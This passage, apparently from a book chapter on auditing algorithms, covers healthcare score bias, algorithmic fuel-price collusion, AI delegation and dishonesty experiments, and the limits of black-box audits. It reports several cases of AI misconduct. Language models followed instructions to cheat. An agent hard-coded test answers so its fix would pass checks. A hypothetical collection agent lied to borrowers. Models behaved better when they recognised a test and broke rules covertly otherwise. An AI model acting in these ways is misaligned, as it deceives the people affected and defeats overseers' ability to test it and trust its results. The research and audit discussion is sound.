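The cause was the developer's choice to train the score to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, the score compared patients' illness poorly even though it predicted their costs well.

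The obvious audit, changing a patient's race and running the file again, would not have revealed this bias, because the score did not use race as an input and so would not have changed. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with data from outside the model on the patients' actual health.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, identify a related weakness in experiments that use names to signal ethnicity. These experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

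The study was only partly an outside audit, because Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the outputs, data on the patients' later health and the objective the developer had set. They say that outside audits can document disparities, but that researchers without this kind of access can only guess at the causes. To find the cause, they needed to know what the developer had told the model to predict, but not how the model weighed each diagnosis. Knowing what the model was told to predict answers Tinbergen's question about development.

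The developer and regulators acted on this evidence without an explanation of any individual patient's score. The developer confirmed the problem on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score, and asked the company to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it.

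### Petrol prices when both stations use software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this data to test whether pricing software weakens competition. The figures below come from a 2020 draft of the study, which covered every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

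The software became widely available in 2017, but the researchers couldn't see which stations used it. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They classified a station as a user if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

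A station might raise its margins and buy software for the same reason, for example because a better manager arrived. To separate the software's effect from such causes, Assad and colleagues used the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software. A head office can encourage its stations to adopt by offering training or subsidies, and this encouragement should have little to do with who manages a particular station.

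| Market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopting station with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which suggests that the algorithms needed time to learn.

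Assad and colleagues think the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. Suppose a station cuts its price by 2 cents. If the rival's manager checks prices once a day, the station attracts extra customers until the manager notices. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the station attracts almost no extra customers and earns 2 cents less on every litre. In markets where both stations had adopted the software, stations did become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, and the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

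The harm to drivers is visible only to someone who compares whole markets. An explanation of any single price would look innocent, because the owner could truthfully say that the software matches the competitor's cuts, which sounds like healthy competition.

Even then, it is unclear whom a forum could hold to account. EU competition law generally prohibits agreements and coordination between companies, not high prices that each company sets separately. According to the draft, there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms it mentions. Identifying a company to hold to account is easier when competitors share one supplier. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage over software that many landlords used to set rents.

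The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase in two-station markets at 28%, not 38%. The researchers also inferred which stations used the software and never observed it at work. But the published version still found that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt it. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple learning algorithms can settle on anticompetitive prices without communicating, and that in small experimental markets they often do so more than people.

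### Asking a machine to cheat

The third scale involves people and machines together. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

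In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine. Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two. Others picked a set of examples for the machine to learn from, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results:

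| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

People cheated most when they did not have to spell out the lie, for example when they could turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine. It is hard to pretend to be honest while writing a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six".

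The researchers then let people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model, with 975 people acting as the human agents. Across the die task and a similar one about declaring taxable income, the human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

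Warnings reduced this, but the most effective one was also the least practical. It explicitly prohibited misreporting in that particular task and came at the end of the user's own instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity would be much easier to use everywhere. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced them all with stronger ones, so the compliance rates are out of date. The finding about the dial will probably hold for longer, because it concerns people.

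A company that delegates decisions to AI could exploit the same vagueness. Suppose a bank manager sets a debt-collection agent to "maximise recovery", and the agent lies to borrowers. The log records the setting and the lies, but no instruction to lie. A faithful explanation of the agent's output might even help the manager, by showing that the lying originated with the agent.

The experiments weaken that excuse. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were right. If ordinary people can foresee that a machine trained on dishonest examples will cheat, a manager should be able to foresee something similar. But this is evidence about people in general and can't prove what one manager intended. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. They also mention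 that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, though this helps only if somebody keeps the records.

### The same result by different means

Much of the recent work on machine behaviour concerns agents built from language models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that studying the underlying model is not enough, because an agent also has memory, tools and a history of interactions. They compare the model to a brain, which makes a person's actions possible without determining them. They propose treating fairness, safety and even accountability as properties of how an agent behaves in context. This works for fairness, which researchers can measure from outcomes, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question somebody. An agent's behaviour can at most make that accountability easier to achieve.

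Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, point out that a good result can hide how an agent got it. Two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. A score that records only the discount can't distinguish them. The paper expresses this with a metric M, such as task success, and a property φ that someone cares about, such as honesty. The metric fails to identify the property if two agents A and B exist for which:

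M(A) = M(B), but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

A behavioural test is then an extra measurement that gives different results for A and B whenever they differ in the property. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each submit a fix for a bug, and both fixes pass all the automatic checks. One agent has repaired the program, while the other has hard-coded answers for the cases the checks cover, so its program will fail on the next unusual case. Someone can tell the two apart by examining each agent's changes or by trying new cases.

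The problem also occurs in machines that don't process language. Cherep and colleagues cite a study of simulated robots in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or off scored as well as ordinary controllers. On a real robot, the resulting jerky movements could damage the hardware.

For accountability, the way an agent reaches a result can matter as much as the result. A court may want to know whether a debt-collection agent threatened people, even if it recovered as much money as a polite one. This is a reason to keep records of an agent's actions as well as to test it. It applies less to the loan model, which has no sequence of actions to examine. Cherep and colleagues classify that model as "static" because it turns one file into one score.

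### Measuring a subject that changes

Language models are awkward subjects for an audit. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework by researchers from 16 institutions, describes several of the difficulties.

A language model's answers are partly random, so one answer is only one sample of what it might say. Suppose an auditor repeatedly sends a lender's model the same application under two surnames, and the model refuses it 15% of the time under one and 10% under the other. With 100 runs for each name, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs each, chance would typically shift it by only about 1.5 points, and a 5-point gap would be strong evidence that the surname affects the decision.

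Answers also depend on wording, so an auditor should try many versions of a question and report how much the results vary. A model can behave as if it had several personalities. *AI Behavioral Science* cites an experiment in which a model trained on one narrow task began giving broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The most serious difficulty for a forum is that companies update their models, sometimes without telling anyone. A bank could dismiss an unfavourable audit by saying that the model has since changed, and an auditor who can't say exactly which version she tested has no good reply. If nobody has kept the old version, repeating the same tests regularly would at least reveal that something had changed.

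Behavioural study of simpler systems can still be useful, but it may be unnecessary. *AI Behavioral Science* says that people can tell how a rule-based system will behave from its design. If the bureau published its table of four scores, for example, nobody would need to run an experiment.

### Models that recognise a test

*AI Behavioral Science* also mentions that models may act differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them. People do this too, which is why psychologists often hide the purpose of an experiment.

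In 2025 Joe Needham and co-authors collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, also in 2025, found that two OpenAI models were less likely to break rules covertly when their stated reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, the models broke rules covertly more often. An audit of such a model could therefore make it look safer than it is.

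A simple credit model can't recognise an artificial file by itself, because it only computes a score from the entries. A developer could still build one that treats artificial files differently, as in the demonstrations that Bordt and colleagues cite. A language model can do this without being designed to. For example, if an auditor invents a loan applicant whose file is suspiciously tidy, the model may detect that the file is artificial.

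The best protection against a system that behaves better when tested is to study what it did when nobody was testing it. Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores of real patients, and Assad and colleagues used prices that real drivers paid. The systems could not have adjusted their behaviour for the researchers, because the decisions were already in the records. This gives a forum another reason to insist on good logs, even if it never expects an explanation. However, researchers can find harm this way only after people have suffered it.

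### When outside access is not enough

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions and read its answers. They describe *white-box* access, which lets auditors examine and modify the model's internal workings, and *outside-the-box* access, which lets them see material from its development, including the training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

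Outside tests easily miss rare faults. If a model goes wrong on one file in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random files has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. An auditor with white-box access can search for inputs that make the model fail instead of relying on random samples. She can also fine-tune a copy of the model to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to the developer's documents and internal test results, may be more useful to a court or regulator. Obermeyer and colleagues would have needed only an afternoon with the developer's documents to make their most important discovery, because the documents presumably said that the score predicted costs. Internal test results may also show what the developer knew, which outside testing can't.

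Casper and co-authors recognise that companies have secrets to protect, and suggest safeguards such as letting auditors work on the company's premises. They also want auditors always to disclose what access they had. This matters because a finding of no discrimination means little if the auditors could send the system only 50 questions.

Their argument shows that outside audits are weak evidence that a system is safe, but it applies much less to audits that find something wrong. If a system refuses people with one surname more often than otherwise identical people with another, the auditor has shown discrimination, regardless of how the system works internally.

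### From a pattern to one person

An audit that proves a pattern may still be of little help to an individual. Suppose auditors send a bank's model thousands of pairs of files that are identical except for the surname. The model refuses 30% of the files with one surname and 24% with the other, and it accepts under the second surname every file it accepts under the first. Of every 100 applicants with the first surname, 24 would be refused under either name, and six are refused because of their surname.

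This is strong proof that the bank's system discriminates. But each of the 30 applicants has only a 20% chance of being one of the six. If a civil court asks whether the surname more likely than not caused each refusal, all 30 should lose if the audit is their only evidence, even though six of them have a good case.

The applicant can learn more if the bank has kept her file and the model, because someone can then run the file again under the other surname. With an ordinary credit model, this shows whether her surname changed the decision. With a language model whose answers are partly random, many runs would show only how much the name raised her chance of refusal.

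A regulator can act on the pattern alone. It can fine the bank without knowing who the six are, and order it to rerun all 30 files without the surnames.
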